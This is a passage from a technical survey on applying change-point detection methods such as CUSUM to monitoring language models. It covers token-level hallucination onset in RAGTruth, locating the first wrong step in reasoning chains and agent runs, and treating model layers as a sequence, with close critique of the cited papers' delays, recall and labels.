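| CUSUM, correlated scores | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The correlated scores pass a threshold of 4.6 at the fourth token, although nothing has changed, because the detector has counted one fluctuation four times. Over long stretches, 19 scores with this correlation provide only as much information about the mean as one independent score, so a 120-token response contains the equivalent of six or seven independent scores. The hallucination score that Itkin trained has an even higher correlation of 0.94 between neighboring tokens.

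Correlated measurements can also cause false alarms outside language models. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) finds that they make a standard industrial control chart raise far more false alarms than it is designed to. In *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), a detector that wasn't adjusted for correlation could raise an alarm every time because of it.

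In Mallappa's data, the lowest windowed confidence in a language model's reasoning chains on competition problems fell by 0.74 as the chains grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens within the same chains, which keeps the confidence values but removes the correlation between them. Confidence drifts slowly, so a longer chain has more chances to reach a low level. A rule that stops a chain when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would therefore stop long chains more often, even if their reasoning were sound.

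Xu and colleagues argue that their guarantees remain approximately valid under dependence, citing a proof that detectors like CUSUM remain consistent. Consistency means the detector finds the change if the sequence is long enough, but it doesn't preserve the run length of e^h between false alarms or the delay formula. The experiments don't test those formulas, because the thresholds of 35 to 125 came from validation data and were deliberately cautious. Taken at face value, the run length formula would guarantee more than a quadrillion steps between false alarms at a threshold of 35.

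The simplest adjustment is to raise the threshold until clean responses cause few enough false alarms, but this doesn't restore the lost information. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) compared two tests with the same 1% false-alarm rate, one that modeled the correlation and one that ignored it. At high correlations, the test that ignored it detected fewer changes and located them less accurately.

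Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, instead subtract the part of each score that earlier scores predict. In the simplest case, with correlation ρ between neighbors and a baseline mean of 0, the detector uses

y_t = x_t − ρx_{t−1}.

Before the change, the y values are independent. If the mean of the original scores then rises by μ, the first y value rises by μ, but later ones rise by only (1 − ρ)μ, because the preceding score has also risen and predicts part of the increase. With ρ = 0.9 and a rise of one standard deviation, the first token after the change provides 2.6 nats of evidence and each later token provides 0.026. If the scores were independent, every token would provide 0.5. Reaching 4.6 nats therefore takes about 76 tokens, compared with about nine for independent scores. It takes longer if the score rises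 gradually, as scores based on overlapping windows of text usually do.

The adjustment also requires an estimate of ρ. Fan and colleagues obtain it from historical data or from an opening period in which no change occurs. For a language model, historical data means clean responses from the same model on similar tasks. The opening of the response is a poor substitute because it may be only a few dozen tokens long and a committed failure may already have begun.

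## Detecting the start of a hallucination token by token

Itkin's study of hallucination onset is the most direct test of this theory on real text. Itkin set several detectors to the same false alarm rate, then measured how many tokens passed between the first hallucinated token and each detector's alarm.

The text comes from RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 responses from six models released in 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered questions, summarized text or turned structured data into prose, using source material in the prompt. Human annotators marked passages that contradict the source or have no support in it. According to *CORTEX* (2026), no other known public benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents has human labels fine enough for token-level tests. Itkin's test set has 2,700 responses, of which 943 contain at least one hallucination. Itkin measures delay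 from the start of the first hallucination in each of those 943, and the false-alarm rate on the other 1,757.

Itkin models the text as switching between two states, faithful and hallucinated, and estimates the probabilities from about two million training tokens.

| Current token | Next token faithful | Next token hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Hallucinated | 0.093 | 0.907 |

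A hallucinated passage therefore lasts 1/0.093 ≈ 11 tokens on average, but a few long passages raise this figure. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, a companion paper, reports that about half of the passages in RAGTruth have five tokens or fewer, and only 9% have more than 20. (Itkin splits the text into whole words, so the delays are really counted in words.)

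Of the 33 features per token, 20 describe the text, for example whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from a model that judges whether the source supports or contradicts each sentence. The other six come mainly from the probabilities that TinyLlama, a small separate model, assigns to the text.

Some features depend on text that a live monitor wouldn't have yet. A word's relative position requires the length of the finished response, and the support scores require the whole sentence. Halfway through a 20-word sentence, a monitor would have to wait ten more words for the support scores, about as long as the shortest delays in the study. Delays in live use may therefore be longer than the study reports.

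### A recurrent network as a learned CUSUM

Itkin's main detector is a recurrent neural network, which reads the tokens in order and keeps a vector that summarizes what it has read so far. At each token, it updates the vector and outputs the probability that the token is hallucinated.

The two-state model shows why this resembles CUSUM. It leads to Shiryaev's rule with one change, which is that a hallucination can also end. If the previous token was hallucinated with probability π, the probability for the next token, before reading it, is

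q = 0.907π + 0.0044(1 − π).

The token's features then change the log-odds by their log-likelihood ratio:

new log-odds = ln[q/(1 − q)] + ℓ(x).

The log-odds therefore work much like a running sum of evidence. They also have a lower limit of −5.4, because q never falls below 0.0044. Faithful text of any length can't build up more evidence than that against a new onset. CUSUM gets the same effect by resetting to zero. Unlike CUSUM, the two-state calculation also has an upper limit on q, since a hallucinated passage may end at any token.

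A recurrent network can learn from labeled examples how much evidence each token provides and how to combine it with earlier evidence. Itkin calls this a CUSUM with a learned increment. *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation* (2019) had already run CUSUM on log-likelihood ratios from a neural network, and *Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning* (2022) had proved that a simple network can reproduce an offline version of the CUSUM test.

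Itkin uses the network in two ways. One raises an alarm when the output probability crosses a threshold. The other feeds the output's log-odds s_t into an explicit CUSUM,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − k),

where k is halfway between the average log-odds on faithful and on hallucinated tokens. The second version accumulates evidence twice, because s_t already reflects earlier tokens.

### Delay and recall

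The table shows the results at an average run length of 100 tokens. The linear score and the boosted trees (a classifier that combines many small decision trees) evaluate each token's features separately.

| Detector | Mean delay among caught onsets | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 30.8 tokens | 0.31 |
| Boosted trees | 17.9 tokens | 0.40 |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 13.4 tokens | 0.30 |
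| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 0.24 |

A conventional CUSUM that fits a bell curve to each feature took about 41 tokens to detect the start of a hallucination. The fastest detector took about nine times the theoretical minimum of 1.3 tokens given by Lorden's bound.

Low recall is the bigger problem. The recurrent CUSUM has the shortest delay but also the lowest recall, catching about 226 of the 943 onsets, compared with about 377 for the boosted trees. Because mean delay covers only the onsets a detector catches, missing the hard cases can make a detector look faster. Suppose detector A catches four onsets with delays of 2, 6, 20 and 40 tokens, while detector B catches only the first two, with delays of 4 and 8. B's mean delay is 6 tokens and A's is 17, although A was faster on both onsets that B caught.

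Itkin therefore also averages the delay over all 943 responses, counting each miss or early alarm as a delay equal to the number of tokens left after the onset. This gives average delays of 56 to 66 tokens.

Counting misses, the recurrent CUSUM has an average delay of about 56 tokens, which is not much better than chance. This average treats a missed onset as a delay equal to the number of tokens that follow it. One of the weaker detectors in the study caught only 2% of onsets and averaged 80.6 tokens, so about 81 tokens must follow a typical onset. Suppose an onset comes at token 45 and 81 tokens follow it. A timer that ignored the text and raised an alarm at random, once every 100 tokens on average, would catch that onset 35% of the time, with a mean delay of 35 tokens. Counting misses, its average would be about 65 tokens. The linear score, with a recall of 0.31 and a delay of 30.8 tokens,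 hardly improves on the timer. The recurrent CUSUM is clearly responding to something in the text, because the onsets it catches are caught much sooner.

Many of the misses are probably alarms raised before the hallucination starts. When Itkin allowed only one false alarm per 200 tokens instead of one per 50, the recurrent CUSUM's recall rose from 0.19 to 0.32, even though a stricter threshold makes each onset harder to detect. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, most clean responses of average length would trigger at least one false alarm.

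Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, measure how many observations a detector needs to catch a change with a chosen high probability while keeping the probability of a false alarm low over a fixed period. This measure avoids the problem with missed onsets. None of the four detectors in the table could meet a requirement to catch even half of the onsets.

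A short delay is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) reports alarms within about 1.2 tokens of the first factual error, which would match Itkin's theoretical minimum. But it gives no average run length, and a detector can react that quickly if it also raises many false alarms.

Missing labels add to the uncertainty. *RT4CHART* (2026), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, describes a re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth responses that raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Their own review of nearly the whole test set found 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels. Some of Itkin's false alarms may therefore have been correct, in which case the thresholds were stricter than necessary. But some hallucinations may have started earlier than the labels show, which would make the true delays longer.

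### Where the speed comes from

Most of the improvement from the linear score to the recurrent CUSUM comes from a better score for each token. Switching from the linear score to boosted trees shortens the detection delay by 12.9 tokens (95% interval 8.8 to 17.0). Adding CUSUM to the boosted trees shortens it by another 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1). Replacing the trees with a recurrent network, which can use earlier tokens in more complicated ways, shortens it by 1.9, but this could be chance because the interval (−1.0 to 4.7) includes zero. Retraining with five random seeds gave similar results. These comparisons also use only the onsets that each detector detected, so part of each difference may come from detecting different onsets.

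The companion paper seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In it, a recurrent network raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.84, and Itkin attributes 44% of that gain, the largest share, to the order of the tokens. But that network reads the response in both directions, so it can use later tokens to score earlier ones. This helps when marking a finished response, but a live monitor doesn't have the later tokens. A network that reads only forward reached 0.80.

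### How much evidence the score provides

Itkin explains the long delays by calculating the score's information rate. Each token adds Y = s − k to the CUSUM before any reset. If Y averages δ after the onset, the sum takes about h/δ tokens to reach a threshold of h.

The false-alarm rate depends on the units of the score. Itkin finds the positive number ω for which

E₀[e^{ωY}] = 1,

where E₀ is the average over baseline tokens. For an exact log-likelihood ratio, ω is 1. For any other score, ω converts its units to nats, and the average run length is approximately e^{ωh}. Solving for h and dividing by δ gives

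delay ≈ ln(average run length) / (ωδ).

The product ωδ is the information rate. It can't exceed D, the divergence between the feature distributions before and after the onset. Because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average,

ωδ − D = E₁[ln(e^{ωY} p₀/p₁)] ≤ ln E₁[e^{ωY} p₀/p₁] = ln E₀[e^{ωY}] = 0,

where E₁ is the average after the onset. The two sides are equal only if ωY is the log-likelihood ratio itself.

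For the recurrent network, ω is 0.95 and δ is 0.82, so the information rate is 0.78 nats per token, compared with an estimated 3.5 nats in the features. At 0.78 nats per token, reaching ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats takes 5.9 tokens. This may also help explain the low recall, since about half of the passages are five tokens or shorter, and a five-token passage provides only 3.9 nats on average.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't help. Halving every log-odds value halves δ and doubles ω, so the information rate stays the same. If the threshold is also halved, the alarms come at the same tokens. Itkin also tried isotonic regression, which can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others while keeping the scores in order, but it raised the rate only to 0.87 nats.

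When the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the information rate is approximately

2m²/σ²,

where m is half the gap between the average scores before and after the onset, and σ is the standard deviation on faithful tokens. Itkin tried to reduce σ by penalizing variation on faithful tokens during training. This lowered σ from 1.12 to 0.59, but m fell almost in proportion. The delay counting misses barely changed, from 55.4 to 54.9 tokens.

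Adding more informative features didn't help either. For responses from Llama-2-7B, Itkin sampled five alternative responses and measured how strongly they contradicted each sentence. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of information per token to the features. But the information rate went from 0.57 to 0.53, and the delay, including misses, went from 51.3 to 52.6 tokens. Both changes were within the variation between training runs.

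Itkin's explanation is that the network loses too much information when it compresses 33 features into one score. The features also change more in spread than in average, and the shift in averages provides only 0.40 nats of information. A CUSUM designed to detect changes in spread and correlation had recall 6.5 percentage points higher than the boosted trees, although Itkin could show this only for the open models.

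The exact log-likelihood ratio is also a single number per token, and by Itkin's theorem it loses nothing, so using a single score can't fully explain the gap between 0.78 and 3.5 nats. Either the networks failed to learn that ratio, or the features contain less evidence than the estimate suggests.

### Testing the theoretical minimum

The figure of 3.5 nats may be too high. If the evidence came from a shift in a normally distributed score, 3.5 nats per token would correspond to an AUC of about 0.97, far above the forward-reading network's 0.80. A high divergence and a modest AUC can occur together if a few tokens provide most of the evidence. But a detector would then have to wait for one of those tokens, so the average evidence per token would predict the delay poorly.

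The minimum of 1.3 tokens is also asymptotic and assumes independent tokens. Itkin acknowledges that dependence probably raises the true minimum and treats 1.3 as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The gap between the detectors and the best possible performance may therefore be less than ninefold.

Dependence is even stronger in the network's output, where neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.94. On clean text, about 22 tokens provide as much information as one independent score. Adjusting the delay formula for this dependence gives an expected delay of about 126 tokens. The unadjusted formula gives 5.9, and the measured delay was 11.5. Itkin suggests that the adjusted formula fails because the alarm comes before the correlations have averaged out. But the measured delay includes only detected onsets, whereas both formulas assume that the hallucination continues until the alarm. Most of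 these responses end too soon for a delay of 126 tokens to occur.

### The first hallucinated token

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined which tokens in a hallucinated passage show signs of the hallucination. They fed the RAGTruth responses from four open models back through the models that wrote them and calculated several scores from the token probabilities. Entropy and perplexity separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from faithful tokens with an AUC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, every score had an AUC only slightly above 0.5.

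This makes sense if the model's predictions are uncertain at the start of an invented name but more certain for the rest of it. Itkin found a similar spike with TinyLlama, whose average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the start of a hallucination. In models that reason about images, *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) found that entropy jumped by 0.245 on average at the first hallucinated token, compared with 0.012 at random positions in correct responses, then dropped sharply at the next token.

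CUSUM is poorly suited to such a brief spike. If entropy followed a bell curve, an AUC of 0.8 would correspond to about 0.7 nats for the first token, and an AUC of 0.55 to less than 0.02 nats for each later one. A whole passage would then provide less than 1 nat on average, far below the 4.6 needed for a run length of 100. Checking each token separately would suit entropy better, but an AUC of 0.8 is too low to avoid many false alarms. Snel and Oh found that the first token was much easier to detect in some responses than in others.

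Part of the spike may be unrelated to hallucination, because invented passages often begin with a name or number, where entropy may be high even when the model is right. Neither comparison with faithful text uses the first tokens of true names or numbers as the control, so the comparisons can't separate the two explanations.

### Probes for invented entities

A probe can use information that doesn't appear in the token probabilities. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues raised the AUC of their linear probe from 0.87 to 0.90 by also training low-rank adapters, small additions to the model's layers. The adapters can change what the model writes, but a penalty during training kept the changes small.

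At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of true entities, the linear probe caught 65% of invented ones and the version with adapters caught 72%. These figures count entities rather than tokens, so they can't be compared directly with Itkin's, though they look much better. If a response names 20 real people, places and dates, and false flags are independent, there is only a 12% chance that none will be flagged. The entity scores also don't show how quickly the probe reacts within a name. The later *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to group tokens into entities and another to judge each extracted entity, so it may not be able to flag a name until the name is complete.

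Obeso and colleagues also tested an intervention on short factual questions that stopped the response when any token's score crossed a threshold and replaced it with an admission that the model didn't know. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds improved accuracy on the questions it still answered, but thresholds strict enough to meaningfully reduce hallucinations also blocked about half of the correct answers.

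Label errors account for some of the probe's apparent mistakes. A human annotator agreed with the automatic labels on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labeling system found 80.6% of the errors but flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The companion paper to Itkin's onset study casts doubt on that study's suggestion that internal probes might provide the more informative features its detectors lack. On RAGTruth responses from Mistral-7B, a linear probe reached an AUC of only 0.57, compared with 0.83 for a recurrent network using the 33 features. Adding the model's hidden states to those features reduced the AUC to 0.79. The experiments by Obeso and colleagues measure something different, since they check entities against facts about the world, while RAGTruth's labels depend on the source document. Itkin also scored every token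 separately instead of taking the highest score in each entity, and used smaller models. A probe that recognizes invented court cases may therefore be little help in detecting when a summary departs from its source.

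## Finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

A written solution to a math problem may have only five to nine steps, which gives a method like CUSUM few steps over which to add up weak evidence. Most detectors therefore score each step and flag the first one that looks wrong, so a single misleading score can determine which step they flag.

### Step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. A step is labeled positive if it is correct and makes progress, neutral if it is correct but makes none, and negative otherwise. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct.

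Labelers mostly saw solutions with wrong final answers that the current reward model rated highly. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, they stopped labeling at the first negative step. The first error in those solutions is therefore always the last labeled step, and a detector that learned this could score well without recognizing errors.

ProcessBench is a test set of 3,400 math solutions written by 12 models. A detector has to return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Zheng and colleagues left the steps after the first error unlabeled because their correctness is debatable. For example, if one step wrongly derives x = 2, a later step that applies valid algebra to that value is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The first error tends to come early, often in the first four steps on the easier problems.

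Of the 3,400 solutions, 2,221 contain an error and 1,179 don't, so always answering "no error" would be right 34.7% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Zheng and colleagues report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. Always answering "no error" gives an F1 of zero, while accuracies of 60% and 90% give 72%.

### The first-crossing rule

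The first-crossing rule flags the first step whose score reaches a threshold, and reports no error if no step does. It is the Shewhart chart applied to reasoning steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a version that flags the first step where the estimated probability that the reasoning is still valid drops below 0.5.

Suppose six reasoning steps have error scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, and we mark the first step whose score exceeds a threshold as the first wrong step. We would mark step 2 with a threshold of 0.25, step 4 with 0.5, and step 6 with 0.8. Scores after the first crossing have no effect, so if step 2 was marked by mistake, the high score at step 6 wouldn't change the result.

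The rule can also flag an error late, because the error looks plausible until its consequences appear. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, have a language model check whether each step follows from the earlier ones and supports the next one. The model then compares up to five possible origins of the error. On arithmetic problems with long chains of dependent sums, this method scored 56.5%, compared with 46.6% for a method that only checks forward. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the checker, it found 80.7% of first errors, compared with 79.7% for the forward method, a difference of two solutions.

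A detector can also look accurate because it rarely raises an alarm. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) tested an arithmetic checker on ProcessBench. Restricting which claims the checker could flag raised the share of its first alerts that fell exactly on the first error from 38% to 46%. But the number of these exact matches fell from 26 to 11, out of 2,221 flawed solutions. Of the restricted checker's other 13 first alerts, 12 came after the first error and one was in a correct solution.

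### Distance from correct reasoning

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) proposes that correct reasoning follows a regular path through a model's hidden states, and that the first error is a sudden departure from that path. The method represents each reasoning step as the average of its tokens' residual-stream vectors after the last layer. These averages also reflect the topic and writing style, so the method has to find the directions that separate wrong steps from correct ones.

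It first subtracts the average of the correct steps in the same solution and divides by their spread. It then keeps the 16 leading eigenvectors of

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − C₀,

where μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of correct steps, and μ₁ and C₁ are those of first wrong steps. (Later wrong steps also count toward μ₁ and C₁, with a quarter of the weight.) This is a contrastive projection, because it favors directions in which wrong steps differ from correct ones over directions in which all steps vary.

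Suppose the vectors have two dimensions. The first reflects the topic and has a variance of 9 among both correct and wrong steps. The second has a variance of 1 in both groups, but its mean is 2 higher for wrong steps. Ordinary principal component analysis would select the topic dimension because it varies the most. In M, the topic dimension gets 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 and the other gets 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, so the contrastive projection selects the dimension that separates wrong steps from correct ones.

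Alvarez and Baheri then describe each transition by the step's projected position, its change from the previous step, and the change in that change. Their theoretical score is the average squared distance between the transition and correct transitions. They call this an optimal transport cost, but prove that it equals a constant plus the transition's squared distance from the average correct transition. In practice, a small neural network estimates the probability that the step is wrong from seven features, such as the distance moved and the change of direction.

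This version, the teacher, can't check new solutions, because centering the vectors requires labels showing which steps are correct. The labels also leak into its features. If only the first step of a solution is correct, that step is the average of the correct steps, so its distance from the average is zero whatever it contains. The teacher's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of an error signal in the hidden states than it appears.

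The student is a recurrent network that Alvarez and Baheri train on the step labels and the teacher's probabilities. It needs no labels for new solutions. However, it reads the solution in both directions, so its score for step 3 can depend on step 9. It can therefore locate an error only after the model has finished writing.

### Why long chains are harder

Alvarez and Baheri prove that the first-crossing rule works if the first wrong step stands out enough. Suppose that correct steps score μ on average and that the first wrong step, θ, scores at least μ + g with probability at least 1 − β. The quantity g is the margin. Suppose also that, with probability at least 1 − α, the estimated scores up to step θ are all within g/4 of the theoretical ones. With a threshold of μ + g/2,

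P(the rule names step θ) ≥ 1 − α − β − (θ − 1)p,

where

p = exp[−c · min(g²/16ν², g/4b)].

Here p is an upper bound on the probability that a correct step scores at least g/4 above average, the smallest excess that could cause an early crossing. The constants c, ν and b describe how quickly high scores become rare among correct steps.

The factor θ − 1 appears because each earlier correct step is another chance to cross too soon. If p is 1% and the first error is at step 20, the chance of an early crossing is at most 19% by the formula. If each of the 19 correct steps independently has exactly a 1% chance, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%. With 99 correct steps, this probability rises to 63%, and the formula's upper limit of 99% is no longer useful.

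To keep the total below 1% for 19 correct steps, p would have to be about 0.05%. Because p falls exponentially as the margin grows, the margin needed grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of earlier steps. CUSUM's threshold similarly grows with the logarithm of the run length. ProcessBench is a weak test of this problem because its solutions average fewer than nine steps. The reasoning responses that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences.

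The theorem doesn't show that real errors have a margin, and Alvarez and Baheri don't measure one. The theorem also doesn't require later wrong steps to keep scoring high. In Alvarez and Baheri's projection, 84% of first wrong steps fell more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, but only 41% of later ones did. If this pattern holds generally, CUSUM would gain little from waiting for more steps.

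### How often the student finds the first error

The table shows how well each detector ranks steps on ProcessBench, and how often it finds the first error on both datasets.

| Detector | Step AUC, ProcessBench | First-error accuracy, ProcessBench | First-error accuracy, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs labels) | 0.91 | 68.7% | 88.4% |
| Student | 0.75 | 34.4% | 92.9% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 46.3% | 43.8% |
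| Attention score | 0.62 | 43.8% | 49.2% |
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 43.2% | 39.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 24.4% | 68.8% |

On ProcessBench, Alvarez and Baheri's student model finds the first error less often than three of the four baselines, although their abstract states that both of their models outperform the baselines. Alvarez and Baheri don't specify whether the accuracy includes solutions without errors. If it does, the student does no better than always answering "no error", which would score 34.7%.

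The student's higher AUC is consistent with this. Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, so a score that simply rises toward the end of flawed solutions could rank steps fairly well without locating that error.

The student's 92.9% on PRM800K may come from the way Lightman and colleagues collected the labels. If the test solutions end at the last labeled step, always naming the last step would find nearly every first error. The student can learn to do this because it sees where the solution ends, whereas the linear probe scores each step separately. Alvarez and Baheri don't say whether they kept the unlabeled steps, so this is only a possible explanation. It would help explain why the student beat the teacher on PRM800K, even though the teacher uses the correct labels. It also fits the student's accuracy of only 9.7% on PRM800K when it was trained on the other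 three datasets.

In the same kind of test, a student that had never seen ProcessBench scored 38.7% on it, higher than the 34.4% in the main results. So training on ProcessBench doesn't seem to have taught the student much about where the errors in that dataset are.

The student also fails to transfer between language models. It found 74% to 76% of first errors when tested on the model it was trained on, but only 27.0% to 35.4% on another. Its AUC fell as low as 0.33 in the cross-model tests, where it usually gave correct steps higher error scores than wrong ones. Separately trained models organize their hidden states differently, and a network that reads the raw vectors can't translate between them.

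Models that read the text do much better. In 2024 Zheng and colleagues asked o1-mini, an early reasoning model, to find the first error, and it averaged an F1 of 88% on ProcessBench. The main advantage of a hidden-state detector would be that it takes little computation, since it doesn't need a second language model to read the solution.

### Comparing with a fixed position

A detector can get some of its accuracy from the usual position of errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tests this with a rule that selects the step a fixed fraction of the way through the response. The target is the resampling onset, which typically came 70% to 75% of the way through responses from the two Qwen3 models studied.

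For the 4-billion-parameter model, the fixed rule came within two steps of the onset in 46.9% of failed responses. A probe trained to find the onset from the whole response reached 46.3%, and it didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rule scored 50.3% and the only probe tested scored at most 42.9%.

The researchers also tried an untrained score, similar to Alvarez and Baheri's idea, that measures how far a step's hidden state is from those of correct solutions to the same problem. Its AUC for identifying the onset was close to 0.5 at every layer, though this test covered only 76 responses.

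These results don't rule out a useful signal. The researchers estimated each onset from at most 16 continuations per step, so some labels are probably wrong. Averaging five of the trained probes beat the fixed rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training setups. But errors also cluster in ProcessBench, so a similar rule would be a useful baseline there.

### Monitoring long reasoning as it happens

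*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only the text written so far. It checks whether the newest step contains an error and whether the reasoning as a whole is now on a wrong path. The two results can differ, because a correct step may build on an earlier mistake, and a model may recover from an error.

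Lu and colleagues took their data from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered factual questions and logic puzzles. The responses contain about 200,000 one-sentence steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step and the state of the reasoning after it, given whether the final answer was right. The researchers discarded responses whose last state didn't match the answer. Experts checked a 5% sample and agreed with more than 96% of the labels.

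To represent a step, the detector averages the hidden states of its tokens, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first because later tokens can draw on the whole step. A probe uses this vector to estimate s, the probability that the step is wrong. Another probe uses the same vector and s to estimate r, the probability that the reasoning is on a wrong path. Training adds a penalty of

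[max(0, s − r)]² · s²,

which discourages r from staying low when the newest step looks wrong. With s = 0.9 and r = 0.4, the penalty is about 0.20, while with s = 0.3 and r = 0 it is only 0.008. There is no penalty when r exceeds s, so suspicion can persist through a harmless step. Unlike CUSUM, the detector doesn't keep a running sum. It relies on the hidden state to carry the relevant history.

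The probe for single steps had an AUC between 0.87 and 0.93, depending on the model. The probe for the state of the reasoning had an AUC of about 0.88 on all three models, but a probe that averaged all hidden states so far did almost as well, at about 0.87.

The researchers also report that the detector's classification at the final step was correct for 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses. But about 73% of that model's answers were wrong, so always predicting a wrong answer would be nearly as accurate. The result was much stronger for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, where 87.5% of classifications were correct and about 48% of answers were wrong.

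Early errors were the hardest to detect. In the first third of Llama's responses, the single-step probes caught 31% to 34% of wrong steps at a threshold of 0.5, compared with more than 80% in the last third. A monitor using this threshold would therefore often miss the first error and react to a later one.

Lu and colleagues propose eight measures of timing and recovery, including these:

- Detection lag is the number of steps from the onset until r exceeds 0.5.
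- The immediate capture rate is the share of onsets with a lag of zero.
- Lingering time is the number of steps for which r stays above 0.5 after the reasoning has recovered.

The results appear only in a chart with normalized scales, so it is hard to tell how many steps a typical delay lasts. Detection lag and the immediate capture rate don't count alarms before the onset, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score perfectly on both. Another of the eight measures is the average length of false alarms, but none counts how often they occur.

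One of their examples is the question of when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. The model identifies Descartes, then starts a confused discussion of his birthplace at step 15. The value of r rises from 0.22 to 0.46 at that step and to 0.77 at the next, a lag of one step. The model returns to the question at step 22 and eventually answers correctly. But r is still 0.71 at the last step, so a monitor that relied on it would have rejected a correct answer.

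Another example shows a problem with the labels. One clue in a puzzle about five golfers is that Mya finished second-to-last, and the question is who finished second-to-last. The model answers Mya after many contradictory steps. Lu and colleagues treat this as a failure because their answer key lists Dan, but the clue shows that Mya is correct. By their own rules, the reasoning should have ended in the correct state. The value of r first exceeds 0.5 at step 12, where the model wrongly claims that two of the clues conflict. But the labels don't mark an error until step 24, so the alarm at step 12 counts as false.

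### Root causes in agent runs

Locating the first error is harder in agent runs because they are longer and their mistakes are more spread out. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark with human labels for the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps. Mistakes in its coding and terminal tasks occur at widely varying positions, so a rule that always picks the same position would be less useful.

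*Error Trace Regression*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, looks for the root cause of a failure in the record of a completed run. For example, a planning error at step 3 might corrupt an agent's memory and tool calls for 50 steps before anything visibly fails. The method measures how unusual each step is compared with healthy runs. A regression then combines this anomaly score with the step's position to estimate the probability that the run will fail.

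In tests on household tasks (ALFWorld), general assistant questions (GAIA) and online shopping (WebShop), the method identified the root-cause step with a sensitivity of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for methods based on each step's log-probability and 0.23 for evaluating only the final outcome. It also reduced the median localization error by 4.1 steps.

Sensitivity is the share of root causes that a method finds, so flagging more steps can raise it. The gain over log-probabilities is most convincing if both methods flag similar numbers of steps. Some of the gain may also come from the step's position, which the regression uses directly. The researchers prove that the estimator is consistent, but consistency doesn't guarantee that it finds the right step in any particular run.

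## Treating layers as a sequence

The layers above a single token also form a sequence, so we can ask at which layer the computation went wrong. Depth then replaces time in change point theory.

Treating layers as a sequence works best for hardware faults. A memory error can flip one bit of one stored weight, so the computation first goes wrong at a single layer. If a clean copy of the model exists, *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) looks for the layer where the damaged model's hidden states diverge from the copy's. On the same input, the difference between the two should be zero at every layer below the fault and nonzero from there upward, because the later layers read a corrupted residual stream.

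Misbehavior is harder to place, because the same undamaged weights produce both good and bad responses and there is no clean copy to subtract.

### What depth shares with time

Layers have a fixed order, and the residual stream accumulates what each one writes, much as CUSUM's running sum accumulates evidence.

But most of the models discussed here have only 28 to 48 layers. With the invented probe and a threshold of ln 100, CUSUM would need about nine layers to detect a change, so in a 32-layer model it would usually miss one that starts in the last eight.

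Each layer also has its own weights, so normal computation changes from layer to layer. *FATE* (2026), a method for finding anomalies in images, measures the cosine similarity between vectors from neighboring layers of an image model on its training images. The similarity is usually 0.85 to 0.93, but it falls to 0.28 to 0.39 at the first layer boundary and 0.65 to 0.69 between layers 22 and 23. The drops occurred at the same four boundaries across three datasets. A detector with a constant baseline could raise an alarm at those boundaries on every normal image.

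*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) points out that states from different layers don't share a scale, because the size of the residual stream increases with depth. The raw distance between vectors can therefore rise in later layers even when nothing is wrong.

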